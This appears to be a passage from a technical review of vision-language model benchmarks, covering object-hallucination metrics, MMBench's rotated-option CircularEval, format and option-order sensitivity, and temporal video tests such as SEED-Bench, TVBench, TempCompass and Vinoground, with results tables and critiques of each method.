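| Qwen-VL | 5.5% | 23.6% | 49.4% |
| CogVLM | 5.6% | 23.6% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6% | 65.3% | 63.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 21.6% | 76.1% | 50.1% |

GPT-4V invented the smallest share of the objects it mentioned, but its descriptions were more likely than Qwen-VL's or CogVLM's to contain at least one invented object, probably because it mentioned more objects. Someone who needs every description to be free of invented objects might choose CogVLM, while someone who needs a full account of the scene might choose GPT-4V.

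Wang and colleagues also cut the descriptions off at different lengths. Coverage and the share of descriptions with invented objects both rose with length, but neither could have fallen, because adding text does not remove an object already mentioned. The experiment therefore shows how quickly errors build up within a description, but not that a more thorough model must invent more. GPT-4V beat LLaVA-1.5 on all three measures.

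AMBER's overall score excludes coverage. It averages 1 − CHAIR with the F1 from a separate set of yes/no questions, so a model that named only one real object per image would score perfectly on the description half. Later work often reports coverage as well as hallucination. *THRONE* combines precision and recall, weighting precision more heavily, and *SARGO* (2026), which trains Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models to hallucinate less, measures the recall of real objects alongside CHAIR.

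### Familiar companions

Many invented objects are things that usually go with something in the picture. In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a model described a plate of broccoli as including a fork. To find the source of such errors, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For this picture, the image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model predicted "fork", then "spoon", then "bowl". The captioning models that invented more objects tended to make errors that matched the text-only model's predictions.

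The newer chatbot models show the same pattern. In AMBER, when a picture contained people or a model had invented people, the objects that models most often invented included boats, backpacks and benches.

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether such errors are random by giving three models five different prompts for each image. On average, only about 30% of the invented objects they counted appeared in just one of the five answers. A model evidently tends to invent the same objects for an image even when the wording of the prompt changes. Some of these objects may have been real ones that the annotators missed, as sometimes happens in MSCOCO, but missing labels would have to be far more common than *RePOPE* found to explain most of the repetition.

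### Why errors come late in a description

Invented details are also more common towards the end of an answer. Sun and colleagues found this in 16,000 InstructBLIP descriptions that people had labelled for errors, and Wang and colleagues found that invented details clustered in the middle and later parts of descriptions from four other models. One explanation is that the model relies less on the image as its own text grows. An early mistake can then lead to others, because the model treats an invented object, such as a bench, like any other part of the text.

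As evidence, Sun and colleagues computed how likely each word in a LLaVA-1.5 caption would have been without the image. Many words were about as likely without it. Later words in a sentence depended less on the image and more on the preceding text than the first words did. This result is only suggestive, because it comes from one caption and grammar makes many words predictable anyway.

Zheng and colleagues interpret inventions as a sign that the model has run out of objects it can recognise but continues until the description seems complete. They argue that length itself is not the cause. When they cropped images to about a third of their area, leaving less to describe, inventions appeared earlier in the answers. Inventions also appeared earlier when the prompt already contained two sentences about the image and asked for other details, and earlier still when it contained more such sentences.

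The cropping result is more informative because cropping adds no text, so a growing reliance on text alone can't easily explain it. Adding sentences to the prompt gives the model more text to rely on, so that result fits either explanation. Both mechanisms could operate together, with the preceding text becoming the main source of suggestions for further objects once the model has described what it recognises.

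Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, looked for this reliance inside the models. Language models compute each new token with the help of attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes. The weights add up to one, so they can be divided into four shares:

start marker + image + instruction + the model's own earlier words = 1

The last share is called the Prelim Attention Score (PAS), after "prelim", the team's name for the words already written. The team computes it in the model's first layer when the model names an object. A high score means the model likely invented the object.

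The tests used LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, each with about 7 billion parameters. In a random pair of one invented object and one real one, the invented object has the higher score about 85% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the best earlier method, which used attention to the image, reached 80.3%. PAS needs no reference description and almost no extra computation.

The result is weaker as evidence about causes. In the same layer, the instruction's share of attention separated real from invented objects almost equally well (84.7% against 84.8% for the model's own words), and even the start marker's share reached 83.5%. Since the shares add up to one, more attention to one kind of token means less for the others. PAS may also partly measure an object's position, because invented objects tend to come late in an answer, when there are more of the model's own words to attend to.

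A second experiment by Hoang-Xuan and colleagues avoids most of this problem by changing the image. They kept the words the model had already written, replaced the picture with a series of others, and compared the model's score for the object's name under the original picture and the substitutes. If the score hardly changed, the picture had contributed little. This comparison picked out the invented object 82.2% of the time, which is better evidence that the model relies less on the image when it names invented objects than when it names real ones. The method is too slow for everyday use because it requires an extra run of the model for every substitute picture.

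In June 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory, where much of the team works, presented PAS as a real-time monitor that could eventually support checks in medical imaging (Clark, 2026, *Seeing Or Guessing?*). The main experiments cover only objects in descriptions of everyday photographs. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues leave wrong attributes, wrong relations and answers to specific questions to future work.

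### When one wrong fact means zero

A list of 80 or even 337 kinds of object cannot capture a misread price or a wrong chart label. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses separate criteria for each image. Its 1,038 detailed images include crowded scenes, documents, software screens and scientific diagrams. Each image has about ten criteria that a description either meets or fails, 10,718 in all.

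Of these, 4,053 are essential facts, or 3.90 per image on average. In a photograph of a vegetable display, one such fact is that the produce sits on shelves or racks. The other 6,665 cover details that models often get wrong, such as that the display has exactly four tiers, or that the description must not mention any people because there are none. The criteria are designed not to penalize knowledge gaps, so a model that correctly describes a cartoon character's appearance does not lose points for failing to name the character.

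If a description misses even one essential fact, its score for that image is zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of the finer criteria it meets:

score = *G* × (finer criteria met / all finer criteria)

Here *G* is 1 if the description meets every essential criterion and 0 otherwise. With four essential and six finer criteria, a description that meets all the essential criteria and five of the finer ones scores 83%. If it meets only three of the essential criteria, it scores 0, however many finer ones it meets.

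Seed-2.0-Lite, a ByteDance model, had the highest score of the 25 models tested. It met 95.59% of the individual essential criteria, but it met all of an image's essential criteria for only 82.85% of the images. Wei and colleagues call this kind of difference a "reliability gap" and interpret it as a lack of consistent perception, but independent errors would produce most of it. With such errors, a model that meets each criterion with probability *p* would meet the average of 3.9 criteria per image with a probability of about *p*³·⁹. For Seed-2.0-Lite, that is 0.9559³·⁹, or about 84%.

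| Model | Essential criteria met | Images with all met, if errors were independent | Images with all met, actual | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 95.59% | 83.9% | 82.85% | 70.07% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 95.52% | 83.6% | 84.01% | 69.88% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.64% | 77.4% | 78.90% | 61.61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.21% | 76.0% | 78.23% | 55.23% |
| GPT-4o | 70.01% | 24.9% | 32.27% | 12.59% |
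| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.99% | 18.6% | 26.20% | 8.37% |

The best models' strict scores are about what they would be if errors were independent, so there is no sign that these models find it especially hard to get several facts right at once. The weaker models score higher than independent errors would allow. Their errors must cluster on the same images, probably the hard ones, which leaves more images without any error. The strict score is still useful because a reader who relies on a description needs all the essential facts to be right.

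A zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model invented something, because leaving out an essential fact also counts as a failure. Penalizing omissions solves CHAIR's problem with short captions. But the judge compares the description with the list of criteria, not with the image, so a model isn't penalized for inventing a detail that no criterion covers. *PerceptionRubrics* is therefore a better measure of how well models report what is in an image than of how much they make up.

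### Models that write the answers and mark them

To build this benchmark, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Seed-1.8 each described every image, then compared and rewrote the descriptions to reach an agreed reference version. Wei and colleagues discarded images on which the three models could not agree, and people checked the rest. Gemini-3-Pro drafted the criteria, and people refined them. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, decides whether each new description meets these criteria.

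This design could hide errors that the three models share, unless a human checker notices them in a fluent reference text that averages 770 words. The checkers caught some, such as dust from a racing car's wheels that a model had described as part of the bodywork, but they said it was hard to stay vigilant. Discarding the disagreements may also have removed many of the images that are hardest for these models.

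The references could favour models from the same families too. One Seed model and three Gemini models took the top four places, which is consistent with this. But Seed-1.8, one of the three models used to write the references, scored only 54.34%, well below Qwen3.5-397B, which wasn't used to write them. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also scored below Qwen3.5-397B, despite being in the same family as GPT-5.2. If there is a family advantage, it isn't large enough to determine the ranking by itself.

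Wei and colleagues compared the results with human judgement using Vision Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. For the five models they compared, the two rankings matched perfectly, and the scores had a correlation of 0.916. Five ranks would match perfectly by chance only once in 120 times, so the benchmark reflects something that people value. However, the five models were GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.6, MiMo-V2.5, Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-4o. The comparison included no Seed or Gemini models, so it cannot rule out an advantage for those families. The models' scores also ranged widely, from 12.59% to 60.81%, which makes them easier to rank.

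Judges can agree on how to rank models and still disagree on individual verdicts. Kaul and colleagues checked their automatic judgements directly against people's, but Wei and colleagues report no such check for single criteria. Small errors by the judge matter more under the strict score. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of the essential criteria that descriptions met, a flawless model would score zero on nearly 8% of the images (1 − 0.98³·⁹).

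Other recent work uses model judges in different ways. *SAGE* (2026) has Gemini-3-Pro compare descriptions with the image itself and rate accuracy and detail separately. This judge can detect invented details that no one anticipated, but it may misread the image. *SARGO* has GPT-4o-mini compare descriptions with human annotations, which reduces the risk of misreading but limits the check to what the annotators recorded.

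Wei and colleagues tested a different judge by having GPT-5.5 mark the descriptions of three models a second time. The models ranked in the same order, although GPT-OSS-120B gave scores about 6% lower. Large differences between models therefore seem reliable, but Seed-2.0-Lite's lead of 0.19 points over Gemini-3.5-Flash seems too small to trust, particularly as Gemini-3.5-Flash got all the essential facts right on slightly more images.

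## Shuffled answer options: MMBench

Scoring free descriptions requires a judge, which can be wrong. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem, but a model can score points on them by guessing or by favouring one letter. To address this, MMBench presents every question several times with the options in different positions.

### Twenty abilities

Liu and colleagues sort their questions under two broad abilities, perception (taking in what the picture shows) and reasoning (drawing conclusions from it). These divide into six mid-level abilities and then into 20 narrow ones, each with at least 125 questions. The last column gives the best score any model reached in the revised 2024 results.

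| Broad ability | Middle ability | Narrow abilities | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Coarse | Style, scene, emotion, quality and topic of the image | 80.4% |
| Perception | Fine-grained, one object | Location and number, attributes, celebrities and landmarks, text | 87.2% |
| Perception | Fine-grained, several objects | Spatial relationships, comparing attributes, human actions | 73.0% |
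| Reasoning | Attributes | Physical properties, function of an object, a person's occupation | 85.3% |
| Reasoning | Relations | Social, physical and natural relations | 74.4% |
| Reasoning | Logic | Tables, charts and diagrams; predicting what happens next | 63.6% |

Attribute reasoning comes closest to testing knowledge. One question shows a picture of mercury, and the correct answer describes it as a metal that is liquid at room temperature. A model has to recognise the mercury and know this fact, so a wrong answer could reflect a perception error or a knowledge gap.

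In other questions, the picture and general knowledge lead to different answers. One shows a map and asks which of the countries shown is furthest south, with Australia, Indonesia, China and New Zealand as options. The answer is Indonesia, evidently because the map leaves out Australia and New Zealand. A model that relies on its memory of geography would choose New Zealand.

To find faulty questions, Liu and colleagues had five multimodal models answer the whole set, then checked by hand the questions that none of them got right. This check would miss a wrong answer key if even one model happened to give the same wrong answer.

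### One question, four passes

Under CircularEval, a model answers a four-option question four times. Each time the options move up one place and the first goes to the end. In the example from the MMBench paper, a picture shows four apples and the question is how many there are. (The paper misprints the last option of the third pass as 5.)

| Pass | A | B | C | D | Correct letter | Model's answer |
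|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A | A |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | D | D |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | C | B |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B | B |

The model is right in three of the four passes, but its answer in the third means one apple, so it fails the question. The software can stop testing a question at the first mistake, which keeps the total computation below four times that of a normal test.

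On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random has a (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, chance of getting all four passes right (about 0.4%, compared with 25% for a single pass). A model that always picks A is right in exactly one of the four passes, so it never gets credit for the question. Guessing succeeds more often on MMBench's questions with fewer options, at 1 in 27 with three options and 1 in 4 with two.

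Rotation doesn't suit every question. One sample question, about what will happen next, has "both A,B, and C" as its last option. When that option moves to the top, it refers to itself and no longer makes sense, so it is easier to rule out.

The table compares single-pass scores with CircularEval scores on the public part of MMBench. The last column shows the single-pass score raised to the fourth power, which is the CircularEval score a model would get if every question had four options and every pass had the same, independent chance of success.

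| Model | Single pass | CircularEval | If passes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 85.1% | 74.3% | 52% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1% | 76.4% | 52% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8% | 79.1% | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.8% | 67.2% | 33% |
| VisualGLM-6B | 63.1% | 36.1% | 16% |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7% | 2.6% | 2% |

GPT-4V lost 10.8 points, far fewer than it would have lost if its errors had been independent across option orders. If it had instead known some answers for certain and guessed blindly at the rest, it would have scored about 80%. Its actual score is much closer to that, so its answers were mostly stable, with a smaller group of questions that it got right in some orders and wrong in others.

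OpenFlamingo v2 answered almost no questions correctly in every option order. It scored 36.7% in a single pass, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If knowledge explained the difference, the model would still have scored about 16% under CircularEval. Questions with fewer options, which are easier to guess, probably account for some of its single-pass score.

Under the stricter CircularEval rule, InternLM-XComposer2 rose from third place in a single pass to first, because its score fell by only 4.7 points. Which model is better depends on the use, since someone who asks each question once would have got slightly more correct answers from GPT-4V.

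CircularEval does not stop a model from passing by choosing the most plausible option from the wording alone. Such a model can make the same choice in every rotation and pass whenever that option is correct. Liu and colleagues therefore separately filtered out questions that language models could answer without the picture.

### Three ways to read an answer

Letter matching, the first step in MMBench's software, works for models that follow the requested format, such as LLaVA, but VisualGLM gave a recognisable letter only 65% of the time. Answers that can't be matched may describe the option in other words, mention several letters or decline to answer. Scores from letter matching therefore depend on following the format as well as answering correctly. OpenFlamingo v2 almost always gave a clear letter but was one of the worst models in the test.

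When the software finds no letter in a reply, GPT-4 matches the reply to an option by meaning, so a correct answer can count whatever its form. If the first option is "teddy bear" and the reply is "a cute teddy bear", GPT-4 should return A. If the reply is "spider" and no option resembles it, GPT-4 should return Z, which counts as wrong.

Using GPT-4 to read unclear replies raised VisualGLM's single-pass score from 39.9% to 63.1%, but GPT-4V's by only 3.6 points. Under CircularEval, Qwen-VL-Chat beat Qwen-VL-Plus by 13 points with letter matching alone but lost to it by 3.4 points when GPT-4 read the unclear replies.

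Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4's readings with volunteers' on about 420 hard cases, replies in which the software had found no letter, and the two agreed on 91.5%. GPT-4 had to read only about 8% of GPT-4V's replies, so if the same rate applied, it would misread around 0.7% of all GPT-4V's replies and 3% of VisualGLM's. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 or a small open model changed no score by more than about 1.4 points.

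SEED-Bench treats the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model never has to output a letter. Li and colleagues say this also removes the effect of option order.

Likelihood scoring multiplies the probabilities of an option's tokens, so a long or unusual phrase tends to score lower than a short, common one unless the software corrects for length. If a picture shows a sofa and the options include "couch" and "chair", a model that recognises the sofa but rarely uses the word "couch" could still give "chair" the higher likelihood. The method also doesn't let the model work out an answer before choosing.

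*Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (2026), a benchmark in English and Arabic, scored models by likelihood and by their written answers. The two measures diverged as models grew. Within the Gemma 3 family, the largest model (27 billion parameters) had the lowest likelihood scores. One suggested explanation is that training a model to follow instructions improves its written answers but makes the underlying probabilities less informative. If so, likelihood scoring is less suitable for newer models than it was for those of 2023.

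### Weak spots in 2024

To find what was hard for all models, Liu and colleagues took the best score that any model reached on each narrow ability and looked at the lowest of these. Three kinds of task stood out:

- judging low-level qualities of an image, such as brightness, sharpness or contrast
- reading tables, diagrams and layouts, even simple ones
- working out where objects are in relation to each other, in two or three dimensions

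The difficulty with image quality is easy to miss in the summary scores. Image quality belongs to coarse perception, where the best model reached 80.4% because it did well on easier abilities such as style and scene. Tables and diagrams are one of only two abilities under logic, so their difficulty is more visible in the logic score. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 35.9% on logic, and even the best models scored 63.6%.

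Commercial models did better on tasks that need outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues compared three of them with LLaVA-InternLM2-20B, the best model trained only on open datasets. The commercial models were clearly ahead at recognising celebrities and at reasoning about physical properties and relations in nature, such as whether two animals are predator and prey. They also led on tables and diagrams, but had no general advantage in the other abilities. This suggests that knowledge gaps explain part of the open model's deficit, though it would also lose points on a predator-prey question if it failed to recognise the animals.

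### Changing only the language model

Three LLaVA models in the test used the same image encoder and the same training data for images and text. They differed in their language model:

| Ability | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | InternLM2 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | 70.0% | 73.1% | 78.3% |
| Fine-grained, one object | 68.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% |
| Fine-grained, several objects | 57.7% | 60.3% | 68.2% |
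| Attribute reasoning | 77.6% | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Relation reasoning | 56.2% | 65.5% | 69.4% |
| Logic reasoning | 33.2% | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Overall | 63.4% | 66.9% | 72.3% |

The three perception scores rose by 8 to 11 points from the first model to the last, although the encoder was the same. MMBench's "perception" scores therefore depend on the whole system. The encoder may supply the necessary information in all three cases, and the stronger language model makes better use of it. This fits the finding in *NoLan* that LLaVA's encoder could distinguish present objects from absent ones even when the full model hallucinated the absent ones.

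On the public questions, LLaVA scored 62.5% with Vicuna 7B and 71.6% with InternLM2 7B, a newer language model of similar size. Moving up to the 20B version of InternLM2 added only another 1.2 points, so size was not the main reason for the improvement.

Part of the gain from using a larger language model is more consistent answers. LLaVA with Vicuna 13B beat the 7B version by 2.1 points in a single pass on the public questions, but by 4.7 points under CircularEval, which requires a model to choose the right answer every time the options are reordered.

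Attribute reasoning scores hardly changed. This is odd because the category depends most on facts, and a better language model might be expected to know more about mercury or the use of a tool. Either the smaller model already knew most of the facts in these questions, or the remaining errors came from misreading the picture.

The Chinese version of MMBench allows a similar comparison because it uses the same pictures with translated questions. Most models scored lower on it, so some of their errors in Chinese must come from the language. For models that scored above 70% in English, the gap was at most 2 points.

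Developers have since deliberately used this dependence. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the smaller models learned from a stronger one in a training stage that used only text, and their reasoning improved on multimodal tasks too. A higher MMBench score in a newer generation is therefore weak evidence that a model's visual perception has improved.

### Option order in newer models

Models seem to favour certain letters mainly when they are unsure. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared easy and hard questions, with the options labelled either A to D or D to A. On easy questions, models chose each letter about as often as it was correct. On hard ones, LLaVA-1.5-13B picked "A" nearly three times as often as it should have, whether A came first or last. InternVL, a stronger model, favoured A only slightly.

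Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 models available in May 2026. They gave each question in six different orders and counted a "flip" if the model's choice changed at least once. ChatGPT 5.5 flipped on 9% of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 11%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 13% and the smallest Qwen3.5 model on 79%.

These figures come from text questions, however. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 29% of questions and Gemini 3 Flash on 35%. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore got at most 71% of the questions right in all six orders.

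Some flips are not due to the order, since the two Gemini models sometimes changed their answer when given exactly the same input again. On MMLU-Pro, one of the text tests, Paruchuri and colleagues estimated that shuffling explained about 51% to 75% of the flips. Some of the MathVision flips are probably noise too. They also had the model rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering, which cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's flips on a set of medical text questions from 30% to 18% but made no difference on MathVision.

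Option order matters most to a model comparison when it changes which model wins. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined six cases from BLINK, a visual benchmark, in which a larger open model had done worse than a smaller one. Reordering the options never reversed the result, but on a jigsaw task, swapping the two options raised the larger model's score by 9 percentage points and removed more than two thirds of the smaller model's lead.

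Rotating the options also leaves other features of the layout unchanged. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) kept CircularEval but varied the option labels (capital letters, small letters, numbers or Roman numerals), the punctuation after or around the labels (four kinds), and the separators between options (line breaks, commas or semicolons). These choices give 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 formats with the same meaning. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OneVision moved from second-last to first of seven models between two of these formats, and its accuracy changed by almost 50 points.

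One cause is how a model splits text into tokens. It may turn "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A", which it is supposed to answer with, never appears in the question. Formats with this problem lowered the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 by 43 points and that of Qwen2-VL by 18. Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4 could handle these formats, and Gemma 3 always keeps the letter as a separate token.

The effects were smaller on MMBench. The same model came first in every format, although the lower ranks changed. When Rosenthal and colleagues replaced MMBench's usual format with the one that had worked best for each model on another test, scores changed by −3.3 to +2.9 points.

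Newer models' scores vary less with format, but they still vary. On V\*Bench, a test with high-resolution images, GPT-5.2 mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% depending on the format. That range of about four points is small compared with its lead over GPT-5.2 nano, which it beat in all 48 formats, but larger than many gaps between neighbouring models in a ranking.

### MMBench scores in 2025 and 2026

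Very small models can now match the best score of 2024. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives 79.9% on the English MMBench for a 2-billion-parameter model, slightly above InternLM-XComposer2. Among larger models, it lists 90.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89.3% for Qwen3-VL-235B, 83.8% for GPT-5 and 83.0% for Claude Opus 4.1.

In its results for the 2026 Qwen3.5 models, Qwen reports 92.8% for the 122-billion-parameter version, 92.6% for the 27-billion-parameter version, 88.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86.8% for GPT-5 mini. In a separate table, it reports 88.2% for GPT-5.2.

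If these are CircularEval scores, as MMBench's rules require, they limit how much option order can still matter on this test. A model that scores 92.8% chose the right answer in every rotation of that share of the questions, so its answer can have changed between rotations on at most the other 7.2%. The much higher flip rates on MathVision suggest that models are still sensitive to option order. This sensitivity shows up less on MMBench because most of its questions are now easy for strong models.

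The remaining differences are hard to use for ranking models. Qwen's 2026 figures cover only the public part of the benchmark, about 1,290 questions, so the 0.2-point gap between the two Qwen3.5 models is about three questions. The 4.5-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too large to be due to chance in which questions were chosen, but a different prompt format or contamination could account for part of it. The Qwen3-VL report also lists GPT-5 mini at 86.6%, nearly three points above the full GPT-5, but few other tests in that report rank the two models in this order.

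## Actions and their order in video: SEED-Bench and later tests

MME and MMBench use still pictures. Questions about video can cover what a single picture usually can't show, such as whether someone is opening or closing a door. SEED-Bench was the only one of the four 2023 suites to include video. Its results raised the question of whether models use the order of the frames at all, which later tests have tried to answer.

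### How SEED-Bench was made

Li and colleagues automated most of the work on the image questions. They took pictures from a large captioned collection and kept those whose machine-written captions had more than five nouns, so there was enough to ask about. Several vision models then turned each picture into text: captions, a list of objects with their positions and attributes, and any writing in the scene. ChatGPT received this text instead of the picture and wrote questions with one correct option and three wrong ones. GPT-4 wrote the questions on visual reasoning. A filter removed questions that language models could answer without the picture, and people checked the rest.

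This method can only produce questions about things the vision models detected, so the test probably contains few objects that models of the time tended to miss.

For video, Li and colleagues considered vision models too unreliable at describing actions. They used labels that people had already given to three video collections, one of simple actions with everyday objects and two of work in kitchens. The human label supplied the correct answer, and ChatGPT wrote the three wrong ones. The questions cover three abilities:

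- *Action recognition:* identifying what happens in a clip. One question offers throwing something and catching it, throwing it and letting it fall, poking it over, and lifting one end and letting it drop.
- *Action prediction:* choosing what comes next, as in the earlier question about potatoes.
- *Procedure understanding:* choosing the list that gives the actions in the right order, such as closing the fridge, carrying the milk, opening it, pouring it and closing it again.

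A model could answer the sample question for procedure understanding by recognising the food, without working out the order of the actions. The four lists contain different actions, and the three wrong ones include a banana, ice cream and cereal. Four orderings of the same actions would have been a better test.

The 12 dimensions of SEED-Bench also vary in size, from 85 questions on reading text to 4,649 on the location of objects. The overall score is the share of all questions answered correctly, so a ten-point gain on location raises it by 2.4 points, while the same gain on reading text raises it by 0.04. The three video dimensions make up about 26% of the questions (calculated from the published scores).

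### Image models ahead of video models

The 2023 results were poor, and the models trained on video did not lead. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Input it was built for | Image questions | Video questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Images | 57.80% | 38.31% |
| BLIP-2 | Images | 49.74% | 36.71% |
| VideoChat | Video | 39.02% | 33.68% |
| Vicuna | Text only | 28.16% | 29.46% |
| LLaMA | Text only | 26.56% | 27.27% |
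| Valley | Video | 32.04% | 25.41% |
| Video-ChatGPT | Video | 33.88% | 23.46% |

Two of the three video models scored lower on the video questions than Vicuna, which received no video. InstructBLIP, an image model, scored highest, but its lead varied by task. It beat the text-only models by less than two points on action recognition. On procedure understanding, even the best model, VPGTrans, beat LLaMA by only 5 points. Most of InstructBLIP's advantage must therefore come from action prediction, where seeing the kitchen can make some options unlikely.

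These scores are out of date, but they show that the models of 2023 got almost no useful information from a video when they had to put its steps in order. The cause is less clear, since a model could have missed the relevant frames, failed to recognise small hand movements, or recognised them but lost track of their order. The results also don't show that training on video is useless, because InstructBLIP had learned from 16 million examples, more than its rivals.

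*SEED-Bench-2* (Li, Ge and colleagues, November 2023) extended the test to 24,371 questions in 27 dimensions, including a fourth for video, and weighted the dimensions equally. Across the 22 dimensions that test understanding of images or video followed by text, the best of 23 open models averaged 59.2%. VideoChat, Video-ChatGPT and Valley averaged between 34.5% and 37.0%.

### One frame, or the frames in any order

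A score on video questions is evidence of temporal understanding only if the questions depend on time. *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022) had already reported that a model trained on single frames did surprisingly well at finding videos that matched a description and at answering questions about videos, because the benchmarks of the time mostly concerned static objects and scenes.

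In *Lost in Time*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) tested this on MVBench, a popular benchmark whose 20 tasks are meant to require temporal reasoning. They asked the same questions with the frames reversed, with the frames shuffled, with one random frame, and with no frames. They then ran the same checks on TVBench, their own replacement for MVBench.

| Input | MVBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro | MVBench, Tarsier-34B | TVBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro | TVBench, Tarsier-34B |
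|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full video | 60.5% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 55.5% |
| Frames reversed | 53.1% | 67.7% | 27.0% | 27.2% |
| Frames shuffled | 56.8% | 61.2% | 36.1% | 38.0% |
| One random frame | 48.5% | 45.1% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| Text only | 38.2% | 35.7% | 33.6% | 34.4% |
| Chance level | 27.3% | 27.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

On MVBench, Tarsier-34B scored 40.3 points above chance with the intact video and 33.9 points above chance with the frames shuffled, so it kept about 84% of its advantage over guessing without the correct order. Playing the video backwards made no difference. GPT-4o scored 47.8% with one random frame and 49.1% with the video. On NextQA, another common benchmark, Tarsier-34B scored 71.3% with one frame, 78.5% with shuffled frames and 79.0% with the video.

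A model may score high on shuffled frames because the questions don't depend on order, or because it can infer the order from what the frames show, for example that batter comes before cake. Single-frame scores are easier to interpret because there is no order to infer from one frame.

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied similar checks to 115 benchmarks with newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash. A single frame was rarely enough. Of 78 benchmarks that had passed the checks for shortcuts in the text, only eight had a one-frame score within five points of the 32-frame score. But the order of the frames mattered little. On 51 benchmarks that had also passed checks with single frames and written captions, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled, and 78% when they saw only one continuous tenth of the video.

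These percentages slightly overstate how much of the ability remains, because the scores include lucky guesses. If a model scores 60% on a four-option test, keeping 96% of that score leaves 57.6%, which preserves 93% of its advantage over the 25% expected by chance. Keeping 78% leaves 46.8%, which preserves 62% of the advantage.

The median also includes many benchmarks that were never meant to test order. Among 15 whose makers claim to test temporal reasoning, shuffling lowered the score by less than 10% on six. But seven of the 15 passed all the earlier checks, and shuffling lowered the score by at least a quarter on six of those, so it is evidently possible to write questions that depend on order.

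### Tests built around order

TVBench has 2,654 questions on ten tasks, such as counting repeated actions, following a moving object and saying which of two events came first. Cores and colleagues wrote the questions from fixed templates and, when possible, took the wrong options from the same video. In MVBench, a question about a change of scene may include the option "From work to the gym" when the video shows neither place. In TVBench, the only options are the two scenes that occur, so the model has to identify which came first.

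Shuffling the frames reduced Tarsier-34B's advantage over chance on TVBench from 22.2 points to 4.7. Reversing them was more informative because it pushed the score below chance. On questions about the direction an object moves, where guessing scores 25%, the model scored 48.3% with the normal video and 4.3% with the reversed one. A model that ignored frame order would have scored the same on both. Tarsier-34B must often have given the direction shown in the reversed video, which was wrong according to the answer key. The best models of 2024 could therefore use frame order to some extent, but far less well than people. People scored 94.8% on TVBench, compared with 55.5% for Tarsier-34B, the best model, and 39.9% for GPT-4o.

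In *TempCompass*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) instead edited videos into sets that show the same things but differ in one aspect of time, much as HallusionBench does with edited pictures. For direction and gradual change, they played a clip backwards. For speed, they stacked a faster and a slower copy of a clip in one frame, then swapped their positions. For the order of events, they made one video with two clips in sequence, another with the order reversed, and a third with both clips playing at once.

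On the multiple-choice questions, people averaged 97.3% and the best model, VideoChat2, averaged 51.1%, while chance was 29.9%. VideoChat2 scored 88.5% on naming the action, which a single frame often shows, but only between 36.4% and 45.5% on direction, speed, order and change.

Zhang, Cai and Lee (2024), in *Vinoground*, object that such edits are unnatural. Joined clips have an abrupt cut, and many reversed clips show things that can't happen, which may make the videos easier to tell apart. They instead found 500 pairs of real videos, mostly under ten seconds long, whose captions use the same words in a different order. In one pair, a man eats before watching TV in one video and after watching TV in the other.

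Each pair produces four questions. A pair counts toward the text score if the model chooses the right caption for each video, toward the video score if it chooses the right video for each caption, and toward the group score if all four answers are right.

| Who answered | Text score | Video score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, full video with sound | 93.4% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| People, 32 silent frames | 91.4% | 90.8% | 85.2% |
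| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 59.2% | 51.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.0% | 38.2% | 24.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 48.4% | 35.2% | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.8% | 28.8% | 10.6% |

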